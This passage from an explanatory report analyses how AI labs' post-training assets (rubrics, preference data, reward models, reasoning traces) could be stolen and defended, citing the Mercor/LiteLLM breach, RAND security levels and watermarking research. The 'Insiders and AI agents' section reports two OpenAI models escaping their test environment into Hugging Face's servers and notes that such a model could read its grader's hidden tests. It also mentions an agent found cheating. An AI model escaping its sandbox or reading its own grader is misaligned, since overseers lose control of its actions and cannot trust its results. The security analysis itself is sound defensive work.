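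An open model such as K3 avoids most of these problems. Early assessments put K3 level with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder, and it cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.80 for Opus. Anyone with enough processors can run K3 privately as a grader, without rate limits or monitoring by a competitor. Each strong open model therefore makes a stolen general-purpose grader less valuable.

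### What theft would add

The last column of the table is a judgement based on these alternatives and on the earlier evidence about how well each asset transfers.

| Asset | Best alternative | What theft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Open-weight models; distillation | Much, until open models catch up |
| Reasoning traces | Traces from open models; traces reconstructed from answers and summaries | Little where open models can solve the problems; probably much where only the lab's model can |
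| Preference data | Public pairs; new pairs judged by an open or rented model | Little for general chat, maths and code; more for specialists' comparisons |
| Reward model | Public reward models; a new one trained on a rented grader's scores | Little, except for copying the lab's choices about tone and refusals |
| Maths and code verifiers | Public checkers and problem sets | Little, apart from hidden tests and unusually hard problems |
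| Rubrics | New rubrics from the same specialists | A moderate amount, mostly time and calibration |
| Environments | Vendors' products; automatically generated tasks | Much for exclusive environments with well-tested graders; otherwise mainly money |

Reasoning traces are the hardest to judge because nobody has tested how much a student model learns from traces from tasks that no open model can do.

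The answer also depends on who is attacking. An American start-up can hire the specialists, buy the environments and run K3 as a grader, so it has little reason to steal anything except the weights and a few exclusive task sets. A company that the vendors and providers refuse to serve has fewer lawful alternatives and would gain more from stealing, especially environments and specialists' judgements.

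## Where are these assets stored, and what have breaches exposed?

AI labs publish almost nothing about where they keep their post-training assets. Outsiders know more about the labs' suppliers, because some publish help pages for contractors and some have had leaks. Open developers such as the Allen Institute for AI also describe how they train their models. Any account of a closed lab's internal systems is an inference from these cases, and a particular lab may work differently.

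### Preference data and rubrics on contractors' screens

Much of the human judgement in these assets comes from outside the lab. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Tampa who trains AI models through Mercor in the evenings. Her team of 40 contractors writes tasks based on invented cases, such as drafting the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan. The case file includes notes from interviews with the parents and the pupil, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information. She estimates that hundreds of people work on the project.

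Everyone who works on a data vendor's project needs to see some of the client's confidential material, and they see it through ordinary office software. According to TechInformed, Mercor's help pages list Slack (for messages), Airtable (a shared database) and Notion (shared documents) as tools a project may use. Copies of a rubric could therefore exist in the lab's own files, the vendor's database, messages about it and the contractors' browsers before anyone trains a model with it.

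The privacy group Noyb says Outlier, a platform run by Mercor's competitor Scale AI, uses more than 900,000 freelancers to evaluate and correct AI answers for customers including Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports that workers hired through Outlier and another platform, Alignerr, read users' chats with Meta's AI, including names and phone numbers. A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

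Vendors of this kind often work for several competing labs, so a lab can lose control of its material without any theft if its vendor makes a deal with a competitor. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* raised the possibility that Meta's 2025 deal with Scale would make Scale's other customers fear for their secret post-training strategies.

After delivery, the lab presumably converts the data into training records and keeps them in its own file storage. Researchers copy samples to inspect them, and the vendor may keep the originals.

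### Verifiers, reward models and traces inside the lab

A verifier is source code, so it probably sits in a code repository with the lab's other software. An environment consists of tasks and graders, which are text and code, and the software that the model practises on. That software usually comes as a container image, a file that packages a program with everything it needs to run, so any number of machines can start identical copies. If the lab bought the environment, the vendor probably has a copy too.

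Verifiers for code also need somewhere to run the programs a model writes. Ettinger and colleagues used a commercial cloud service for this. They published their tests, but a closed lab using such a service would send its hidden tests to another company's computers.

A reward model exists as a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its parameters, and as a running copy that scores answers during training. The checkpoint is probably in the same storage as the checkpoints of other models. Labs retrain their reward models as the policy improves, so they may also have a series of old checkpoints, which they have less reason to guard carefully.

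Reinforcement learning produces reasoning traces as a by-product. One pass over Olmo 3's 105,000 prompts with eight attempts each would produce 840,000 answers, slightly more than the number of samples DeepSeek used for its student models. The answers would take up about 20 gigabytes if they were as long as R1's traces. They would cover only 105,000 different problems and include many failed attempts, though failed attempts do little harm in training. Engineers need logs of these answers to find out why a run went wrong or whether the model was cheating, so a lab may have large collections of traces.

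### What the training systems have to exchange

During training, the assets have to be available to running machines. The table shows the exchanges in one step of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier.

| Component | What it has to receive | What it sends on |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, a copy of the policy that writes answers | Prompts, and new weights after each update | Answers |
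| Verifier | Answers, and the reference answers or tests | Pass or fail |
| Grading model | Prompts, answers and rubrics | Scores |
| Reward model | Prompts and answers | Scores |
| Trainer | Prompts, answers and scores | Updated weights |

The generator can work without access to the hidden tests, as can the trainer without the rubrics. But datasets often store a prompt and its reference answer in the same record, so a machine that can read one can read the other. A closed lab may also divide the work differently, for example by running simple verifiers inside the training program.

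These assets are exposed for as long as training runs, which was 10 hours for DPO on the smaller Tulu model and more than 21 days for Olmo 3's longest reinforcement learning run. Large training systems also break down often, as NVIDIA's did, and engineers who have to repair one quickly will want broad access to it.

### How large the files are

A preference pair contains a prompt and two answers. If together they come to 2,000 tokens of four characters each, a pair takes up 8,000 bytes and a million pairs take up 8 gigabytes. A reward model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at the same precision and one terabyte at 8 bits.

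Labs can defend against theft by limiting how much data can leave their networks. The last column is based on an assumed limit of 10 gigabytes a day.

| Asset | Assumption | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rubrics | 4 kilobytes each | 40 MB | 6 minutes |
| Tests and set-up files for 24,667 coding tasks | 100 kilobytes each | 2.5 GB | 6 hours |
| A million preference pairs | 2,000 tokens each | 8 GB | 19 hours |
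| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 16 bits per parameter | 16 GB | 1.6 days |
| A million reasoning traces | 6,100 tokens each | About 25 GB | 2.5 days |
| Final weights, a trillion parameters | 8 or 16 bits per parameter | 1–2 TB | 100–200 days |
| Full container images for the same coding tasks | 1 gigabyte each | About 25 TB | Nearly 7 years |

The limit on outbound data would protect the weights well, because the lab would have months to notice the theft, but a thief could take the preference data within a day. Only full container images are larger than the weights, and they are mostly public software, with secret parts that fit in a few gigabytes.

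If the lab tightened the limit to 100 megabytes a day, copying out the million pairs would take 80 days, but copying the rubrics would still take less than ten hours. A tight limit is also much easier to apply to weights than to text, because hardly anyone needs to move weights off the machines that run them, whereas researchers and contractors have to read preference data on their own laptops. If 500 people each open 100 pairs a day, 400 megabytes leave storage legitimately each day, and in 20 days they have opened as much data as the full set contains. A thief's copying would be hard to distinguish from this traffic by volume alone.

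Nor does a limit on the lab's network cover the copies held by vendors, which are where the documented leaks have occurred.

### Scale AI's open documents

In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The documents contained internal instructions, training data and other project material, and at least seven were confidential manuals for Google's projects.

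These manuals could be read without a break-in. Contractors use them to learn what the customer considers a good answer, so they serve much the same purpose as a rubric. A competitor could also infer from them which weaknesses the customer was trying to fix. But a thief couldn't use them to train a model directly, and would still have to produce the judgements they describe.

Outsiders could also edit some of the files. Someone who changed the instructions could have led contractors to choose the wrong answers, and the lab would then have trained its model on those choices.

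### The Mercor breach

The March 2026 breach at Mercor is potentially much more serious because Mercor was producing training data for several leading labs at once. It began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services and has nearly 95 million downloads a month, according to TechInformed.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes and contained code designed to collect passwords, cloud credentials and other keys. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. Some companies installed LiteLLM only because it was a component of other programs. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations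 Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that over 2,500 organisations were affected.

Security researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP. Lapsus$, an extortion group thought to be working with TeamPCP, then claimed to have Mercor's data. On 31 March, Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes Mercor as the campaign's first victim to officially confirm it was affected. Mercor said it had contained the incident and hired outside investigators. TechInformed reports that the company's spokesperson wouldn't say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data.

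Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of data: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports a smaller claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the group published samples that appeared to include Slack data, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It is unclear how the group got in, but Hartman cites a report that it used a stolen credential for Mercor's private network, which would fit with malware built to collect credentials.

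In early April, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported only three facts as established: the LiteLLM compromise had reached Mercor, Mercor had contained it, and at least one large customer had stopped work.

That customer was Meta, which paused its projects indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic did not comment publicly on its exposure, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

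### What the labs may have lost

The Next Web, drawing on Wired's reporting, writes that the breach may have exposed how labs select data, instruct the people who label it, and plan their training. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the attackers took customers' datasets and details of the customers' secret projects. Neither account establishes that any particular lab's data was taken from Mercor.

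A million preference pairs would make up only 0.2% of four terabytes, so the sizes that Lapsus$ gave don't show whether the haul included the most valuable training data. Contractors allege in lawsuits that the breach also exposed screenshots of their computers, and any taken during work might show a lab's task, rubric or model output.

A vendor's records would also give a competitor only part of what it needs. Mercor would know which tasks a lab ordered, how contractors should judge the answers and what the finished data looked like. It would have no obvious reason to hold the lab's reward models or weights, or to know how the lab mixed the data with other sources or which training settings worked. The Tulu runs showed that those settings matter a great deal. Specialists' rubrics would be easier to use, because a thief with a capable grader can apply them to any model.

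ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes the stolen data as a bargain for a buyer. It cites an alleged asking price of $1 million for non-exclusive use, while Mercor pays its contractors over $1.5 million a day, so the price is about 0.2% of a year's contractor pay. But an asking price is weak evidence of value, because the sellers could sell the same files many times, may not have known what they had, and had to find buyers willing to risk prosecution. No public evidence shows that a competitor has trained a model on the data.

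### Lawsuits and later events

Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April, and HR Dive counted at least four cases in one Californian federal court that month. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports at least seven proposed class actions by 23 April. The plaintiffs say that the breach exposed recorded job interviews and facial biometric data. Some also object to Mercor's ordinary practices, accusing it of monitoring contractors' computers and of training clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Bloomberg Law describes a later suit against Mercor, LiteLLM and another vendor, Delve.

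These cases are about the personal information of workers and applicants, so the courts may never have to establish what happened to the labs' training material. The labs also have little incentive to publish the results of their own investigations.

A Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause in April. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers but reported that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach. Mercor was then in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double its value in October 2025. Most of its largest customers had apparently stayed, which may mean they found little damage or couldn't easily replace its experts.

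*Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October attackers compromised LiteLLM's release process and published another version that stole credentials. LiteLLM had rebuilt that process after the March attack.

Fireworks AI, a vendor that handled driver identification data for Uber, also had a breach in October. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that someone used stolen internal credentials to access images of drivers' licences. Fireworks allegedly acknowledged that the intruder had also accessed keys and tokens linked to some customers' accounts. Such keys could give an intruder access to whatever a customer stores with a vendor, including training data, though this case doesn't involve post-training assets.

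### Insiders and AI agents

An employee or contractor with legitimate access could steal these assets without breaking in, though there is much less public evidence about theft by insiders. In October 2026, a court ordered a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to remain in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The accusation concerns conversations rather than training files, but recordings could capture know-how that isn't in the files.

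AI models can also gain access that nobody meant to give them. In 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. A model that escaped this way and reached its own grader could read the hidden tests it was supposed to pass.

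## How can a developer protect them while still training with them?

Researchers, contractors and training systems use post-training assets every day, so a developer can't lock them away. Most published security guidance doesn't address how to protect these assets.

### What the existing rules cover

RAND's 2024 framework covers only the theft of weights from frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the best of their time. It excludes training data, partly because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it, and so don't fully control it. That reason applies to most pre-training text but not to rubrics that a lab commissions for itself. The 2026 framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers techniques and know-how but excludes "model weights and raw datasets".

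A reward model falls partly under both the 2024 report and the 2026 framework. Its file consists of weights, which the 2024 report covers, but that report assumes that weights take up terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice. An 8-billion-parameter reward model takes up only 16 gigabytes. The method used to train a reward model is know-how under the 2026 framework, which gives the training of verifiers and judges as an example. A rubric is arguably know-how in written form, so the 2026 framework fits it better.

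A preference dataset has the weakest claim to either. The 2026 framework treats data as a separate input, though one could argue that a preference dataset isn't raw because it records so many judgements. Only the instructions to annotators and the method of choosing prompts would clearly count.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights. It defines a weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A reward model's parameters would count only if the reward model were itself a frontier model, which is doubtful because it produces only a score. The definition doesn't cover rubrics or preference pairs, since they aren't parameters.

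The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also focuses on model theft and unreleased parameters, though its general measures for network and staff security would help protect other files. Companies' safety frameworks have had a similar focus. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, first applied in May 2025, aims mainly to make weights harder to steal.

### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last, and illustrate them with an invented company where one team has found a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr Chen, on another team, has to decide what data to collect next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix. If the company has no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens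 of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

She needs only one fact about the recipe. From level 2 up, she gets a summary instead of the recipe, and the higher levels add checks on how the summary reaches her. The last two columns of the table apply the same steps to a reward model and a set of rubrics, which the RAND example doesn't cover.

| Level and attacker | Dr Chen's request | Reward model | Rubric set |
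|---|---|---|---|
| 1: an amateur with $1,000 and a few days | She reads the full recipe in a repository open to all staff | Any employee can download the file | Any employee can open it |
| 2: a skilled individual with $10,000 and several weeks | The other team's leader sends her a summary | Only the team that trains it can download it | Each team sees the rubrics for its own field |
| 3: ten professionals with $1 million and several months, or an insider | An authorised researcher writes a summary without the techniques, and the system logs the transfer | Other teams send answers to a service and get scores back | Contractors see one task at a time, and the system logs each view |
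| 4: a hundred specialists with $10 million, a year and a state's support | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique mark | The file has its own encryption key, and two people must approve any copy | Each field has its own key, and each reader's copy has a mark |
| 5: a thousand experts with up to $1 billion and several years | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and a summary arrives on a physical drive after a security review | It runs only on an isolated network, next to the model in training | Specialists write and apply rubrics on secure premises |

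The reward model is the easiest of the three to restrict, because the people who train with it need only its scores, not its parameters. Rubrics are the hardest, because a doctor who writes or checks one has to read it in full. At level 5, contractors could no longer do this work at home in the evenings, so the lab would lose many of the specialists it now hires.

The levels are cumulative, and a lab can choose different ones for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2.

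### A service that returns only scores

During reinforcement learning, the training program can send answers to a separate machine that holds the reward model and returns only scores. A thief who breaks into the training program then finds no reward model to copy. The same arrangement can keep rubrics and hidden tests secret from everyone except the people who maintain them.

A thief can still learn a good deal from the scores. A thief would need at most 180,000 scores to label as many pairs as Gao and colleagues used for their imitation reward models. One pass over Olmo 3's reinforcement learning prompts, with eight attempts each, needs 840,000, so a request limit low enough to stop imitation would also stop training. Returning only each answer's advantage within its group, which is all GRPO needs, wouldn't help much either, because a reward model learns from differences between answers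 to the same prompt.

A thief can also train directly on the scores. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three student models with GRPO, using scores from larger models such as GPT-6 Astra. The students generated every answer themselves and received none of the scoring model's text. Their accuracy on code and maths tests rose by 1.3 to 5.6 percentage points.

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a provider could detect this kind of training afterwards. They had the scoring model slightly favour certain habits, such as a particular way of solving a problem. On the maths prompt, for example, it might favour answers that add the multiples of 3 and 5 and subtract the overlap, rather than list every number. It would add 5 points out of 100 to a good answer that used the favoured method and subtract 5 from one that used the other. Answers scoring below 60 would keep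 their ordinary score.

The formula for the ideal policy shows why such a small change leaves a trace. Adding $\delta$ to one answer's reward and $\delta'$ to another's multiplies the odds between them by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta-\delta'}{\beta}\right).$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, the two adjustments are 0.05 and −0.05. With the earlier $\beta$ of 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, so a student that would have used the two methods equally often uses the favoured one 62% of the time. This estimate is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The mark can't reverse the order of two answers whose original scores differ by more than 10 points, so it does little damage to training. In the experiments, it changed the students' accuracy by between −0.3 and 2.1 points.

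To test a suspect model, the provider asks it new questions and counts how often its correct answers show the favoured habits. Li and colleagues ran this test on eight marked students, and all eight scored higher than every unmarked comparison model. None of 40 models from other families crossed the detection threshold. Ordinary further training didn't remove the mark, but reinforcement learning aimed at removing it cut the shift in one student's habits from about 15 points to 1.8.

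The test detects a student that trained on marked scores. It hasn't shown whether a reward model trained to imitate those scores would pass the mark on to its own students. A thief who takes the original model file may escape the mark altogether, because the preference that produces the mark is in the scoring model's instructions. Li and colleagues suggest, as future work, building the preference into the model's parameters.

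### Splitting, deleting and encrypting

At level 5, a lab uses separate suppliers for its most sensitive projects, so that an attacker who breaks into one gets only part of the material. This reduces the worst loss but makes a small loss more likely. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, independently of the others. With one vendor, the lab has a 5% chance of losing everything. With five vendors that each hold a fifth of the work, the chance of losing everything falls to about one in three million, but the chance of losing at least a fifth rises to

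$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%.$$

The average loss is the same in both cases. Breaches aren't fully independent, because several vendors may use the same vulnerable software, as Mercor and thousands of other companies did.

How the lab divides work among vendors also affects what a breach exposes. If one vendor handles all the medical rubrics, a single breach exposes the whole field. Spreading each field over five vendors limits a breach to a sample of every field, but even a small sample can be valuable. In *s1*, a thousand well-chosen reasoning traces were enough to close most of the gap with the model that produced them.

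Short retention limits how much old material an intruder finds. If a lab keeps its training logs for three years, an intruder who stays in its systems for 60 days can copy about 1,155 days' worth, including those written during the stay. If the lab keeps them for 30 days, the intruder gets 90 days' worth, or 8% as much. But those are the most recent logs, probably from the lab's best model. Deletion also has a drawback for the lab, which may want old preference data to train a new reward model or old logs to find out when a model started cheating.

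A lab can also delete copies and keep the original. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend copies that expire automatically, and at level 3 they suggest assembling sensitive material only when a job needs it. This approach suits rubrics and preference data because researchers often export samples and forget about them.

At level 4, each group of assets has its own encryption key, so an attacker who obtains the key to the preference data still can't read the reward model. At level 3, the lab can already divide its most sensitive keys among several parties so that no single person can use them. Encryption protects files in storage, but the training program has to decrypt them, and so does anyone who reads them on a screen, so encryption can't stop a contractor from photographing a rubric.

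### Marking each person's copy

A lab can tell whose copy of a document leaked if every reader's copy differs slightly. Nine places with two possible wordings each are enough to give 512 people different versions of a rubric. The lab should vary only the wording, since changing the points would change what the model learns.

Two readers who compare their copies can find the differences, and a language model can paraphrase a rubric in seconds. To trace a leak, the lab also has to see the leaked copy, and it may never see one if a competitor trains on the rubrics privately. Marks of this kind probably deter employees and contractors better than they deter outside attackers, who would be using somebody else's copy.

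Marks in a reward model's parameters have a similar weakness. They could help identify the file itself if it surfaced. But as *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out, classical watermarks of this kind assume the owner marked the suspect model, and a lab had no chance to mark a student model that someone else trained.

### Watermarks that pass into a student

A watermark in the reasoning traces can reach the student, because the student learns from the marked text. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe one developed at Meta. A language model normally picks its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. TextSeal replaces this randomness with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. If token $v$ has probability $p_v$ and the key gives it a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, the model writes the token with the largest value of

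$$R_v^{1/p_v}.$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. Raising each number to the power of 1 divided by its token's probability gives 0.32 and 0.41, so the model writes the second token, even though it is less likely. Averaged over all possible keys, the model still writes the more likely token 60% of the time, so the text should be no worse. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether those of the chosen tokens were unusually high. TextSeal alternates between two keys, because with only one the model would always give the same answer to the same prompt.

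Sander and colleagues report that student models trained on watermarked text inherit a detectable signal. The watermark is weak wherever the model generating the text is almost certain of the next token, as it is after "33 + 19 =", so mathematical reasoning traces may need to be long to carry much of it.

Not every watermark of this kind survives distillation. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested an older method that favours certain tokens. With 20 questions per test, they detected the watermark in a Qwen student 88% of the time but never in either of the two Llama students.

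The paper's own method had better results. A language model rewrites a tenth of the traces to include an arbitrary association between a secret trigger and a target. A student model that has learned the association produces the target when the lab gives it the trigger.

| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
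| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

Ma and colleagues then tried to remove the mark by paraphrasing the traces, deleting text around equals signs, and using a method designed to scrub watermarks. The mark survived all three attacks, each of which made the student worse at maths. But they ran the attacks themselves and assumed that the thief didn't know what the hidden message looked like, though an employee who stole the traces might know. The students were also small and all trained by supervised fine-tuning.

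A mark may also fail to prove that a file was stolen, because the lab trains on these traces too and its own models may learn the mark and repeat it in public. A competitor's model could then pick up the mark from the lab's public service, or from transcripts that customers have posted, without any break-in. A positive test would show that the lab's material had probably reached the competitor's model, but not how.

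### Traces that teach badly

Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to make traces useless for training. They had a language model propose rewriting instructions, trained small test students on the rewritten traces, and kept refining the instructions that reduced the students' performance most. The teacher was a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Students trained on its rewritten traces scored below 20% on two sets of maths problems, and their accuracy was up to 61% lower than that of students trained on the originals. The drop in performance was larger for stronger students, and paraphrasing the traces increased it.

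The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one set of problems and 22% on the other, because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. But that model had 120 billion parameters, far more than the teacher. A frontier lab has no stronger model to rewrite its best model's traces, so it shouldn't expect such an improvement. Two competing methods harmed the teacher as well as the student.

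Nobody has tested this defence against the trace reconstruction that Zhang and colleagues used. It might well fail, since reconstruction can start from the final answers, which the rewriting leaves correct.

Even a perfect version would protect only what customers see. The lab can't train its next model on traces that harm models trained on them, so it has to keep the originals, which a thief would take instead. If the defence worked well enough on the public service, it would make stealing the originals more attractive.

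### What restriction costs

Restrictions that keep thieves out also slow the lab's own researchers. Post-training depends on people reading one another's data. NVIDIA's team, for example, examined what its coding agent did and discovered that it was cheating. A researcher who can see the scores but not the rubric may not notice that the rubric rewards the wrong thing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that strict separation is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

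Restrictions that slow research could easily cost more than the assets are worth. By one estimate, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a year of research makes training 2.83 times as efficient. If restrictions slowed research by 10%, the gain would be only 2.55 times, and the lab would need 11% more computing to reach the same result. On a computing budget of $1 billion, that is $110 million a year, more than twice the highest estimate for DeepSeek's entire collection of coding tasks. The same slowdown would also erase a three-month lead over an otherwise equally fast competitor in two and a half years.

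This calculation assumes that all the progress comes from the lab's own research, when much of it is public, and the 10% is a guess. It also leaves out what the lab loses when a competitor uses the stolen material. But it shows that a lab shouldn't put all its post-training assets under the strictest controls just because it can.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that defending against strong attackers would require the strictest measures and that these were costly, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Security levels 1 and 2 impose little burden, and constraints become noticeable at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 can involve travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and even on-site living quarters, and some measures take years to prepare. For most post-training assets, level 2 with a few measures from level 3, such as a scoring service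 and logged access, is probably a reasonable compromise.

### A worked ranking

A lab that can't restrict everything has to decide where to start. One simple method is to score each asset from 1 to 5 on its value to a thief ($V$), the difficulty of replacing it lawfully ($D$), the number of people and firms with access ($A$) and the cost of restricting it ($C$), and then calculate

$$\text{priority}=\frac{V\times D\times A}{C}.$$

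The scores below are illustrative. They follow the evidence on each asset loosely, and nobody has measured them.

| Asset | Value | Difficulty of replacing | Access | Cost of restriction | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces for tasks that only the lab's model can do | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 16.7 |
| Specialists' rubrics | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 15.0 |
| Exclusive software environments | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 12.0 |
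| General-purpose reward model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8.0 |

The traces rank first, even though few people can read them, because a thief couldn't get them anywhere else. If a new open model learned to do the same tasks, anyone could generate similar traces. The difficulty of replacing them would fall from 5 to 1 and their priority would drop to 3.3, which would rank them last. The lab would then do better to spend its effort on the rubrics.

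The cost of restriction can change the order too. If the lab's specialists all work from home and would quit rather than come to a secure office, the cost of restricting the rubrics might be 5 instead of 3. The rubrics' priority would then fall from 15 to 9, below that of the environments.
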